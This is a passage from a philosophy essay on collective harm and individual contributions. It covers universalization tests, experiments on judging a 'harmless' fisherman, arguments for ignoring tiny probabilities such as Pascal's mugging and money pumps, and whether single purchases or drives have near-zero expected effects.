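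The view also implies that a rescuer can participate in a murder. In another of Nefsky's cases, villains are raising the water in a canal to drown a man who can't swim. Someone who jumps in to save him raises the water by a tiny, harmless amount and so counts as taking part in the drowning. The view also makes participating too easy, since adding a single drop to the water cart is enough. If all ten thousand helpers gave one drop each, the ten thousand men would have one pint to share.

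These cases show that merely adding to a quantity doesn't give someone a moral reason. They don't affect Kutz's claim about people who knowingly share a harmful project, because the rescuer has no such project. So Kutz's account may explain what is wrong with being a surplus torturer, but it helps much less with the surplus polluter.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

People who share no project can still judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it, a method psychologists call universalization. Taken literally, this question would make it wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone did. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, suggest asking instead what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Becoming a dentist is acceptable by this test, because people already feel free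 to do so and most don't want to.

Moral philosophers have developed the idea in several ways. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Some Kantians take this to rule out acts that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them. A fisherman who uses a powerful new hook to catch more fish would fail this test if no fish would be left once everyone used it. Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. Contractualists ask which principles everyone could agree to, or which nobody could reasonably reject. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) connects universalizing with agreement by explaining that people who universalize are checking that nobody claims a privilege they couldn't grant to everyone.

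These tests can give different results. A factory owner who pollutes to save money might still save money if every other factory did the same, so the act need not defeat its purpose. A rule consequentialist would condemn it if the deaths from the combined pollution were worse than the cost of clean production, and the people breathing the smoke could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

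The standard objection is that ignoring what other people will actually do can be disastrous. The best rule for Chappell's two surgeons is to take the first train. But if one of them knows that the other will take the second and follows the rule anyway, the two people they could still have saved together will die.

The rule could instead require each surgeon to take the first train unless the other is going to take the second. This gives the right answer, but similar exceptions weaken the case against surplus polluters. If a rule allows people to pollute whenever stopping would help nobody, an owner who knows that 900 others will pollute can keep polluting without breaking it. Making a rule depend more on what others will do brings it closer to a test of each act's own effects.

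Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, takes a contractualist approach that takes into account that some people may disobey. She rejects a ban on every kind of act that would be harmful if enough people did it, because it would forbid a walk through a fragile wilderness even when hardly anyone else will go there. But she also argues against asking too few people to hold back. Suppose three chemicals are harmless separately but together produce a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical into a lake, thirty the second and forty the third. Under Parfit's 1984 rule about the smallest group, only the first twenty would have to stop, and the gas would still form if one of them disobeyed. Kahn prefers a principle based on Nefsky's theory, under which all ninety would have to stop.

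If each person asked to stop does so with a 95% probability, independently of the others, asking only the first twenty has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of preventing the deaths. Asking all ninety raises this to about 56%, because keeping any one of the chemicals out of the lake is enough. This requires seventy more people to give something up, though Kahn thinks it also shares the burden more fairly.

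Another answer to the objection appeals to imperfect duties. In Kant's ethics, a perfect duty requires or forbids particular acts. For example, it forbids making a lying promise. An imperfect duty requires people to adopt an aim, such as helping others, but leaves them some choice about when and how to pursue it. A driver with an imperfect duty to limit climate change could still drive a sick relative to hospital, but couldn't leave the problem entirely to others. Kahn notes that in 2021 Nefsky also accepted an imperfect duty of restraint.

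An imperfect duty avoids the disaster with the trains, because a surgeon whose aim is to save lives has to consider which train the other surgeon will take. It also allows people to pursue the aim in more effective ways. Kahn thinks people's main duty is to work towards institutions that can prevent such harms, and that duties of restraint matter when the harm is likely to come before those institutions do. But if drivers can choose when to hold back, each can always put it off. It is also unclear why leaving the car at home would serve the aim if one journey makes no difference. Nefsky argues that Kantian principles, like appeals to solidarity, need a prior account of how the act could be useful.

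### How people judge a harmless fisherman

Levine and colleagues tested whether people reason by universalizing, concentrating on threshold problems such as overfishing. In their first study, 150 people recruited online read twelve stories about wrongdoing and said which of four explanations were convincing. In 77% of responses to the threshold problems, participants accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did the same. They accepted the explanation that the act had harmed someone in only 20%.

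The main experiments asked people to judge an act described as harmless. Twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake, and a new hook would let them catch many more fish. Nothing bad will happen if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, none of the others want to use it. In the second, they would all like to but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. John's act has the same effects in both versions, so the harm he does can't explain any difference in people's judgements.

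To test whether people were merely copying a local norm, a further experiment kept the others' wishes the same and changed whether the hooks could ever harm the fish. In a third experiment, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. He didn't need the fish, so his plan would still work if everyone used the oil.

| What John wants to use | What the story says | Share who found it acceptable |
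|---|---|---|
| Hook | Nobody else wants it | 76% |
| Hook | Everyone else wants it but abstains | 44% |
| Hook | Everyone wants it, and the fish would be safe | 93% |
| Hook | Everyone wants it, and the fish would die out | 51% |
| Motor oil | Nobody else wants it | 71% |
| Motor oil | Everyone else wants it but abstains | 42% |

The motor-oil result suggests that people consider how everyone would fare, not only whether an act would defeat its own purpose. But the experiments don't show whether people are looking for the rule with the best results or for one that everyone could accept. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of the psychology of agreement, treats universalization as contractualist thinking, while Levine and colleagues leave the question open.

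Only a minority of people showed the pattern clearly. When each participant judged John's act with six different numbers of people interested in the hook, 55% always found it acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where enough people were interested to harm the fish. The researchers also interviewed 191 children aged four to eleven in a Boston park about acts such as taking a stone from a path. Some children heard a story both with and without other children wanting to do the same thing, and 79% of them gave the same answer each time. Among the rest, 26 objected only when the others wanted to do it too, and 11 objected only when they did not.

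The researchers excluded many adults who failed questions about the stories, including 394 of the 1,000 recruited for the first hook experiment. This was reasonable, because someone who doesn't believe that the others will abstain may think that John is risking real harm. But the percentages therefore describe people who accepted an unusual set of facts, and may not apply to the general public.

The team repeated the first study with similar results and found the same pattern in stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams. Two later studies extended the idea to other settings but did not directly repeat the hook experiments. According to *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025), an economics paper, people in a 2023 study by Kwon and colleagues universalized without prompting when they judged rule-breaking. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tried a universalization prompt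 on language models that share a simulated fishery.

Fairness might explain much of the pattern. When everyone wants the hook, John can use it safely only because the others give up something they want. When nobody else wants it, or when the fish are safe whatever happens, he doesn't depend on anyone's sacrifice. A separate group read the version where everyone wants the hook. Of these participants, 86% accepted universalization as a good explanation of why John's act was wrong, but 56% also accepted unfairness.

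The results are good evidence that some people object to taking part in a practice even when they accept that one more participant does no harm, but they don't show whether those people are right. A consequentialist can say that "What if everyone did that?" is a useful question in ordinary life, where others may copy John or the fish may be closer to collapse than he thinks. On this view, people keep asking the question even when the story rules out both dangers. A contractualist can say that John wrongs the others by claiming a freedom that he needs them not to use. Both explanations predict the same survey answers.

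## The view that very small probabilities may be ignored

Someone who contributes to a collective harm may admit that one more contribution could be pivotal and still say that the chance is too small to matter. Parfit thought this a mistake whenever the stakes are high enough. But since the eighteenth century some mathematicians and philosophers have argued, for reasons unrelated to collective harm, that a rational person may treat a small enough probability as zero. Philosophers call this probability discounting. Risk managers have a similar practice and call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to leave out of a decision.

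### Muggers, coins and long shots

The best reason for ignoring some very small chances is that if we ignore none, it seems we should sometimes pay people who are almost certainly lying to us. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, retells a case called Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal is almost sure that this is a lie. But if he thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that it is true, paying has an expected value of a thousand happy days. If he is more doubtful, the mugger can promise more days.

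Some philosophers reply that the more a mugger promises, the less we should believe him, so the expected value need never become large. That may be right about muggers, but some small chances of enormous benefits don't depend on a stranger's word. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, imagines a donor choosing between a malaria charity that will certainly save a thousand lives and research into a mythical substance, which has a 1 in 10^18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but its expected value is a billion lives, a million times that of the charity.

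The St Petersburg game has the same feature without any doubtful promises. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and you win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + …, which is $1 + $1 + $1 without end. Someone who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any price to play, even though three players in four win $4 or less. Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less to people the more they have. Kosonen points out that this doesn't help if the prize is something that may not lose its value in this way, such as days of life.

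Expected value is a long-run average, so a regular customer has good reason to take into account a 1 in 25 chance of triggering a butcher's order. This gives no reason to pay the mugger, because someone who accepted a one-in-a-quadrillion offer every day for eighty years would almost certainly lose every time.

### From Bernoulli to Monton

Daniel's cousin Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, answered instead that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. The French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000 in 1777. He took this to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet's threshold, published in 1785, was 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which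 Condorcet thought nobody would worry about.

In 2014 Nicholas Smith revived this view, arguing that people are permitted, though not required, to ignore small enough probabilities. He said that every standard for a practical activity allows some tolerance. A builder who needs a board 10.5 cm wide, for example, can use one that is a millimetre or two out without making the building worse. The comparison is of limited help, because we know that the extra millimetre doesn't matter to the building, while the dispute is about whether a tiny chance of catastrophe matters to a decision.

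Bradley Monton went further in 2019 and argued that people ought to ignore very small probabilities. His main reason is that we live only once. Someone who keeps chasing enormous payoffs will very probably have a worse life, and has no other lives over which to average the results. Monton thinks the threshold can reasonably vary from person to person. He would pay about $50 to play the St Petersburg game, which implies that his own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

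Monton's argument is about prudence and is weaker in ethics. When a person takes a small risk with other people's lives, the risk-taker's own single life is not at stake. And if millions of people take similar risks, some of the disasters will happen.

### Which chances to leave out

"Ignore small chances" could mean several things. Suppose that a rescue plan will almost certainly save ten lives, but that four other outcomes each have a chance of 1 in 2,000: the plan could kill a million people, or it could save one million, two million or three million. Suppose also that the threshold for ignoring a chance is 1 in 1,000.

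The simplest rule, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. This removes all four unusual outcomes. Another rule, tail discounting, orders the outcomes from worst to best and removes the same amount of probability from each end. Here the worst 1 in 1,000 contains the million deaths and a small part of the ordinary result's probability, and the best 1 in 1,000 contains the two largest rescues, so the chance of saving one million remains.

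| Rule | What remains | Value of the plan in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Everything | 2,510 |
| Naive Discounting | Ten lives saved | 10 |
| Tail discounting | Ten lives saved, or a small chance of a million | 511 |

Naive Discounting is seriously defective because its verdict depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of drilling into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls, and half of those have blue asbestos and half brown. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the risk of releasing asbestos is large enough to count. But the risks of releasing blue asbestos and of releasing brown asbestos are each only 1 in 20,000, so someone who lists them separately can ignore both and drill.

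One could treat outcomes as the same whenever they are equally good or bad, which groups the two kinds of asbestos together again. But the rule can then rank an option above one that is certain to do at least as well. Suppose the threshold is 1% and ticket A has a 1.8% chance of paying $100. Ticket B wins in the same circumstances, but in half of them it pays $101 instead of $100. B is obviously better. Yet each of its prizes has only a 0.9% chance, so the rule excludes both and values B at nothing, while it values A at $1.80.

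This violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it might turn out better and can't turn out worse. In simpler violations the two options are ranked equally, as when a tiny chance of a million dollars is valued the same as nothing. Discounters can fix those by using ordinary expected value to break ties. That doesn't help ticket B, because there is no tie. Tail discounting does better because it cuts the top 1% from both tickets, which leaves each with a 0.8% chance of $100. The tie-breaker then favours B.

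We can also divide outcomes by who is harmed. In Kosonen's example, someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person has a negligible chance of being hit when the bullet falls, although it will probably hit someone. If we round each person's risk down to zero, the shot counts as good for everybody. Someone who ignores small probabilities but wants to condemn the shot has to consider the chance that at least one person is hit, and must give up the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for each person.

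None of this settles where the threshold should be. Buffon's is about 200 billion times higher than Monton's. Wherever the threshold is set, a chance just above it still gets its full weight, so with Monton's threshold a chance of 1 in 2 quadrillion can still outweigh a certain good if the payoff is big enough. That seems hardly less fanatical than paying the mugger. Barrett answers that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap. Some chances are clearly small enough to ignore, even if nobody can say exactly where they begin. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but chances just above the vague region are still as hard to take seriously.

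### Kosonen's money pump

Kosonen thinks the most serious problem for discounters is that someone can exploit them with a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. The pump works on discounters because a probability that is negligible now may stop being so after they learn more.

Barrett gives a simple version with two boxes, called Risky and Safe. The threshold here is 6%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers easy. There is a 10% chance that the boxes are winners.

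| | Winners, 5% | Winners, 5% | Losers, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

Cutting the top and bottom 6% removes both the million dollars and the zero from Risky, leaving it worth $20. Safe is worth $55 by the same rule. So if someone offered you Risky for free or Safe for $5, you would follow the rule by paying $5 for Safe.

You then find out whether the boxes are winners. If they are, Risky has a 50% chance of paying a million dollars, a chance too large to ignore. If they are losers, Risky contains $20 and Safe only $10. Either way, you want Risky, so you pay another $5 to swap. You have now spent $10 on the box you could have had for nothing.

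Foreseeing the trap doesn't let you avoid it. Suppose you can either buy Safe now or wait for the news and then take either box for free. You now prefer Safe, but you know that if you wait, you will choose Risky. So you buy Safe, even though you could have had it for free by waiting.

Discounters can escape this problem by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, as Quinn advised the self-torturer to do. They can also reply that few people will meet such a trader. But the example shows that their view is unstable even if nobody exploits it, because whether a chance counts depends on when you ask, and a person can know that whatever news they receive would reverse their preference.

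### When the harm may happen anyway

In the cases so far, the disaster or the prize is itself very unlikely, but most collective harms are not. A polluter may think that a lake has an even chance of dying without his waste, and that his waste makes its death very slightly more likely. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nearly every practical case has this form, including voting, where the better candidate usually has a fair chance of winning already.

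Tail discounting doesn't allow the polluter to ignore a small increase in the chance that the lake dies. That chance is already 50%, so the lake's death is outside the tail and any increase in its probability counts in full. Barrett makes the same point about the donor. If there is a 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist even without the research, tail discounting no longer excludes the extra 1 in 10^18 chance that the research would add, and the donor should fund the research after all.

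Barrett prefers a version that discounts small chances of *making* a large difference. We compare each outcome with what would have happened otherwise, then ignore the improbable extremes of those differences. This would excuse the polluter, whose waste almost certainly makes no difference to whether the lake dies. This version comes closest to what people mean when they say their contribution is too unlikely to matter.

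The view that very small probabilities may be ignored also leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose that a die roll decides which of three equally likely columns in a payoff table determines what you are paid, and that a one-in-three chance counts as small enough to ignore.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Option B | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| Option C | $2 | $2 | $6 |
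| Option D | $3 | $3 | $3 |

Swapping A for B gains $1 in two columns and loses $3 in the third. If you ignore the one-in-three chance of the loss, B is better than A. For the same reason, C is better than B, and D is better than C. But D is worse than A, because D pays $3 for certain and A pays $4 for certain.

A realistic threshold only makes the circle longer. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, you could start with $1,001 and make a thousand swaps, each with a 999 in 1,000 chance of gaining a dollar and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a thousand. You would end up with exactly $1,000. This is the self-torturer's predicament with risk in place of pain. It is also uncomfortably similar to the situation of a community in which every act of pollution brings a small gain and a slightly higher risk of a large loss.

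Tarsney proves that the problem is general. Suppose that outcomes can always get better and that people should prefer a better certain outcome to a worse one. Then anyone who always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, however much is at stake, must have circular preferences. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should settle for a weaker view that allows gaps in their preferences. Someone with no settled preference between A and B may choose either, as long as they remember their earlier choices and refuse the last swap. A polluter could use this view to defend some acts but not an unlimited series of them.

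### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith thinks that discounters are wrong to use probability to decide which risks may be ignored. He would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, even though the drive might kill someone, but he would not get them by entering an innocent person in a lottery with one fatal ticket, no matter how many tickets there were. Probability can't explain the difference, because with enough tickets the lottery is safer than the drive.

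According to Smith, a fatal crash on a short, familiar drive would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who fainted, but drawing the marked ticket would not, because it could come up as easily as any other. He calls a risk like the ticket's a high normic risk, however improbable it is. In his theory, an agent may ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes and calculate expected value from the ordinary probabilities of the rest.

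Smith gives each possibility a degree of abnormality, starting from 0 for the most normal. "Blue or brown asbestos" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, since explaining the presence of either kind explains why there is asbestos. So dividing a risk that counts into kinds cannot make it disappear. On this view, the value of the rescue plan depends on how the unusual outcomes would come about. The plan is worth 2,510 lives if someone draws the result from a barrel, because all of those outcomes then count, but it may be worth only ten if each would take a bizarre chain of accidents.

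The theory therefore doesn't allow Kagan's chicken buyer to ignore the chance of completing a crate, even if crates held a billion chickens. Nothing strange has to happen for a purchase to complete one.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, raise three objections. In the first, two playground paints are identical except that one causes cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. If we ignore the condition, the paints count as equally good, although the safe one is plainly better. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies that ordinary expected value can break the tie. That works when the paints are otherwise identical, but if the dangerous one cost a penny less, it would count as better once we ignored the condition, so the tie-breaker would not apply.

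Their second objection is that the theory lets people ignore dangers that are cheap to avoid. Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are abnormal conditions that can kill, yet doctors can treat both cheaply. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence, and symptoms that need explaining make a disease less abnormal. Lyme disease may have no clear symptoms at first, but Smith thinks someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the chance of having it when booking a holiday. Finding a bite could change that.

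The third objection concerns extreme dangers. High levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials are both more abnormal and more harmful than low levels, so the theory seems to let people ignore radon exactly when it is most dangerous. Smith replies that a high level in one batch would be hard to explain if the batch had passed a thorough test, but not if people know only that the average level is low. He accepts that people may sometimes ignore even a small chance of catastrophe. For example, a shopper needn't choose a route according to the chance of hitting a diplomat's car and so starting a nuclear war.

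These replies are reasonable, particularly since Smith permits people to ignore abnormal risks but never requires them to. But he 
raises a problem himself, and leaves it open, that is more damaging for collective harms. For example, twenty supports might hold up a damaged roof that will fall if any one of them fails. Each has passed its checks, so the failure of any particular support would be abnormal. By Smith's rule, the failure of at least one is no less abnormal. But if each has a 3% chance of failing, independently of the others, the roof has a 46% chance of falling. Abnormality does not add up in the way that probabilities do, and Parfit's argument about the reactors concerned small risks that add up.

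### Rounding down only what we cannot estimate

Another proposal is to distinguish chances we know from numbers we have more or less made up. Hayley Clatterbuck defends this in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises on charitable giving. The chance that a fair coin first lands heads on the hundredth toss is tiny, but we know exactly what it is. When Pascal assigns a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, he has no evidence that could distinguish this from one in a trillion or from zero.

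Clatterbuck compares such evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide. Monton had made a similar point by adding a second mugger. Suppose one mugger offers you a billion dollars for your wallet, but you can imagine another who will give you two billion for refusing. Paying has the higher expected value only if the first mugger is more than twice as likely as the second to hand over the money, and nobody can judge that. Monton concludes that we should ignore both possibilities.

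This approach gives a less arbitrary reason for a threshold, because the threshold lies wherever the evidence is too weak to distinguish between probabilities. It still uses expected value when the chances are known. But it doesn't solve the St Petersburg game, in which every chance is known.

It is harder to explain why poor evidence should favour zero. If all we know is that a chance lies between zero and 1 in 900 million, the evidence fits the top of the range as well as the bottom. Clatterbuck admits that rounding down looks reckless when the chance is of averting a catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, and advises choosing a higher figure when underestimating would be much worse than overestimating. But the figure then depends on the stakes, which the mugger can always raise.

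The best answer is that the mugger's case has remote possibilities on both sides, whereas the asteroid's danger lies mostly on one side. When remote possibilities point in every direction, a calculation that includes only the vivid ones is likely to be worse than one that includes none. Caution about such calculations is sensible, but it does little to excuse someone whose pollution might do great harm and has no comparable chance of preventing it.

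### What it costs to count every chance

Someone who finds all these rules unattractive might go back to counting every chance in full. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020 that this also has unattractive consequences. In their example, you have a year to live, and the devil offers to replace it with a 99.9% chance of ten happy years. You accept, and he then offers a hundred years with a chance 0.1% lower, a thousand years with a chance slightly lower again, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you have a chance of about 2 in 10^22 of living for 10^50,000 years, and you will almost certainly die at once.

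This leaves three options, none of them comfortable:

- **Recklessness:** accept every trade, and with it fanaticism, since a tiny chance of something good enough is then better than any certain good.
- **Timidity:** refuse some trade, which means that at some point no increase in the payoff, however vast, could make up for a minute reduction in its probability.
- **Intransitivity:** say that each trade is an improvement but that the last position is not better than the first.

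Discounters are timid. Barrett treats the trades as another sorites paradox, in which a vague threshold explains why we can't identify which trade to refuse. But a discounter must still say that some trade should be refused, or at least that for a range of trades it is unclear whether to accept.

There is also a direct argument for fanaticism, which resembles Elga's argument about the two lottery tickets. Suppose you prefer saving one life for certain to a 20% chance of saving a thousand. These numbers stand in for a much smaller chance of saving many more lives. Now suppose some people are also being saved on a distant planet, where your choice has no effect. Five outcomes are equally likely.

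| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if you choose the certain life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total if you take the gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With either choice, the total has the same chances of being 1, 2, 3 or 4. The remaining 20% chance is of a total of 5 if you choose the certain life and 1,000 if you choose the gamble, so the gamble gives the better total. If events on a planet you can't affect are irrelevant to your choice, the gamble must also be better when the planet is left out. The same reasoning works for any probability, given a long enough list of possibilities on the distant planet.

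This example is hard to fault, but a result by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, which Kosonen and Barrett both report, weakens the general argument. The argument relies on the principles that distant events are irrelevant and that we should prefer whatever gives better chances of good results. These principles contradict each other when applied to gambles with infinitely many possible results, like the St Petersburg game. A fanatic can restrict the first principle to finite cases, but then has to explain why distant events should matter in infinite ones.

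Fanatics are also open to a worse money pump than Kosonen's. They must value the St Petersburg game above every prize it can pay. Suppose you own a ticket for the game, and you pay a small fee to swap it for a ticket to a separate game that pays a dollar more at every stage. The second game ends and you have won some finite amount. You value a fresh play of the first game above that amount, so you will pay any sum you are asked to get your old ticket back.

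An older way to avoid fanaticism is to put a limit on how much any outcome can count, so that no payoff is large enough to dominate a decision. Kosonen and Barrett both think this has worse results in ethics. If the world is already near the limit, a 90% chance of 10^27 more happy lives can count for less than saving a thousand lives for certain. Kosonen adds that a large number of extra happy lives might not make up for an equally likely headache.

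Barrett concludes that discounting is at least as respectable as the alternatives. That seems right given these puzzles, since every view about vast payoffs requires us to reject something that looked undeniable. The puzzles therefore don't show that we must count a one-in-a-quadrillion chance in full, but they also don't support ignoring chances that are merely small.

### What the engineer refutes

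Parfit's case of an engineer with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is a good counterexample to the views of Buffon and Condorcet, whose thresholds are both higher than one in a million. It is not a counterexample to Monton's view, because one in a million is about two billion times his threshold.

An engineer should surely think about even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people. But the argument weakens when there are no more people to put at risk. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of killing them all has an expected loss of four millionths of a life. For the expected loss to be one life, the engineer would have to endanger two quadrillion people, nearly all of them in the distant future, and few of us have firm convictions about that. Such a chance is also unlikely to arise often enough to make disaster probable.

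The engineer's case is harder for Martin Smith's theory. A reactor part that has passed its tests will fail only if something goes wrong that needs explaining, so his theory may allow the engineer to ignore the possibility of failure, however probable it is. Clatterbuck's view avoids this problem. If the one-in-a-million figure comes from good test data, it is a known chance and the engineer has to count it. If the figure is a guess, the danger still lies on one side, and Clatterbuck would advise against rounding down.

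The engineer case refutes high thresholds but not discounting itself. However, a threshold low enough to be consistent with the case does little to excuse people who contribute to ordinary collective harms. The voter's chance of deciding a presidential election, about 1 in 100 million, is far above Monton's threshold, and the chicken buyer's 1 in 25 is above everyone's. A discounter could try to excuse the voter and still condemn the engineer by choosing a threshold of 1 in 10 million. But an engineer could then ignore a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a hundred million people, which is no easier to believe than the original claim of Parfit's opponents.

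## Whether one contribution's expected effect is close to zero

The customer in Kagan's butcher's shop can't dismiss a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order as too small to matter. But real supply chains are longer and messier than Kagan's. If a purchase had a 1 in 10 billion chance of changing what farms produce, and would change it by only 5,000 chickens, its expected effect would be one two-millionth of a chicken. Someone can make this kind of inefficacy objection without ignoring small chances or imperceptible effects. The objection is a claim about how markets, the climate and elections work, so it could be true of one and false of another.

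### The Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it would be wrong to take a gas-guzzling SUV out on a Sunday just for fun. He thinks global warming is a very serious problem that governments are morally obliged to address. But he goes through the principles that might forbid the drive and finds none he can defend.

The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which will happen whether or not the driver goes. *It's Not My Fault* compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already in flood. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, calculates that a joyride adds to the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in about the same proportion as one drop from an eye-dropper adds to a flood a metre deep and over forty times the area of Vatican City. Vance agrees that the drop does no harm, but he thinks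 the drive is wrong for reasons that don't depend on its effects.

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that governments have the duty to fix the problem. If a bridge is unsafe, the government should repair it, and a citizen has no obligation to fill one crack, even though the bridge would be safe if everyone did. Citizens should instead press the government to do its job. He thinks it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to make such drives illegal than to stay at home and do nothing else.

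However, the same objection can be raised against political action. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, points out that one more signature on a petition, or one more person at a protest, seems unlikely to change anything. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that a campaign has a small chance of changing what millions of drivers do. That is a good reply, but it relies on expected value, so anyone who uses it must also work out the expected value of the drive.

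### Richard's T-shirts

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that such calculations often favour the person who doesn't cooperate. Singer, Norcross and Kagan had treated the expected effect of buying a chicken as equal to the average effect. Budolfson replies that this would be reasonable only if buyers knew nothing else, but they usually know something about how far away the next threshold is.

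In his example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement. They cost so little to make that he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, although for years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. A neighbour buys the leftover shirts and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows all this can be almost certain that one more purchase won't affect how many shirts Richard prints.

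Budolfson calls the expected effect "essentially zero", and a simple model shows how close to zero it could be. Suppose sales to other customers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95% of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. Your purchase triggers the larger print run only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sell. Since 18,000 is six standard deviations above the mean, the probability of this is about 1.2 × 10^−11. Multiplying that by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of 0.00000006 of a shirt.

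But this figure holds only if you are certain about Richard's rule. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the threshold is somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000, with each number equally likely. Perhaps paper has become more expensive, or the neighbour has bought a gas heater. Your chance of crossing the threshold is then about 0.1 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, and the expected effect is 0.05 of a shirt. That is nearly a million times as large as before. Being less sure about sales also makes a big difference.

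| What the customer believes | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|
| Threshold at 18,000, standard deviation of sales 500 | 0.00000006 |
| Threshold at 18,000, standard deviation of sales 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Threshold at 18,000, standard deviation of sales 1,500 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation 500, but a 10% chance that the threshold is anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000 | 0.05 |

A 10% chance may be too high. If the threshold had always been 15,000, Richard would have printed more shirts long ago, so the only doubt is whether he has recently changed his rule. But even a 1 in 1,000 chance would make the expected effect 0.0005 of a shirt, thousands of times the first figure. When a model's estimate is extremely small, most of the expected effect can come from the possibility that the model is wrong.

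Hedden replies to Budolfson that buffers move thresholds but don't remove them. Spare stock makes a purchase less likely to trigger a change in production, but it also tends to make that change larger. If Richard printed another 5,000 shirts for every 5,000 he sold, a customer who didn't know how close sales were to the next threshold should expect a purchase to add one shirt to production. Buffers bring the expected effect close to zero only for someone who knows that sales are far from a threshold.

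The two sides need to know different things. Budolfson has to know roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy, and to be extremely confident about both. It would also be enough for him to know that producers deliberately keep their thresholds away from expected sales, as Richard seems to do. Hedden considers this possibility but sees little reason to expect it from thousands of independent farms and firms. Hedden has to know that buyers' uncertainty about how many others will buy covers much of the gap between thresholds, and that the change in production at each threshold is about as large as the gap.

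### How meat production responds

Budolfson thinks we do know enough about meat. Shops and wholesalers always have some that goes out of date and ends up as dog food or animal feed. He says the reliability of these buffers is what matters, since even a small one can absorb a single purchase if it is always there.

This inference is too quick, because a shop can waste chickens and still adjust its orders to expected sales. It might throw some away because it orders 110 for every 100 it expects to sell. Even with this buffer, each extra expected sale would add 1.1 chickens to its orders. Richard's customers make no difference because he prints the same number of shirts however many he sells, and the leftover shirts are only a sign of this.

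Budolfson's other example, electricity, has a similar problem. He says that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much electricity power stations produce, because the change is too small to measure. But a grid stores little energy, so generation has to follow consumption closely, and even a change that nobody can measure can have close to the average effect.

His evidence about beef is stronger. Ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and accept whatever price they get. When conditions worsen, many feed the herd less. Ranchers who lease government land tend to graze as many cattle as their permits allow. Even if one shopper somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent, the number of cattle would hardly change.

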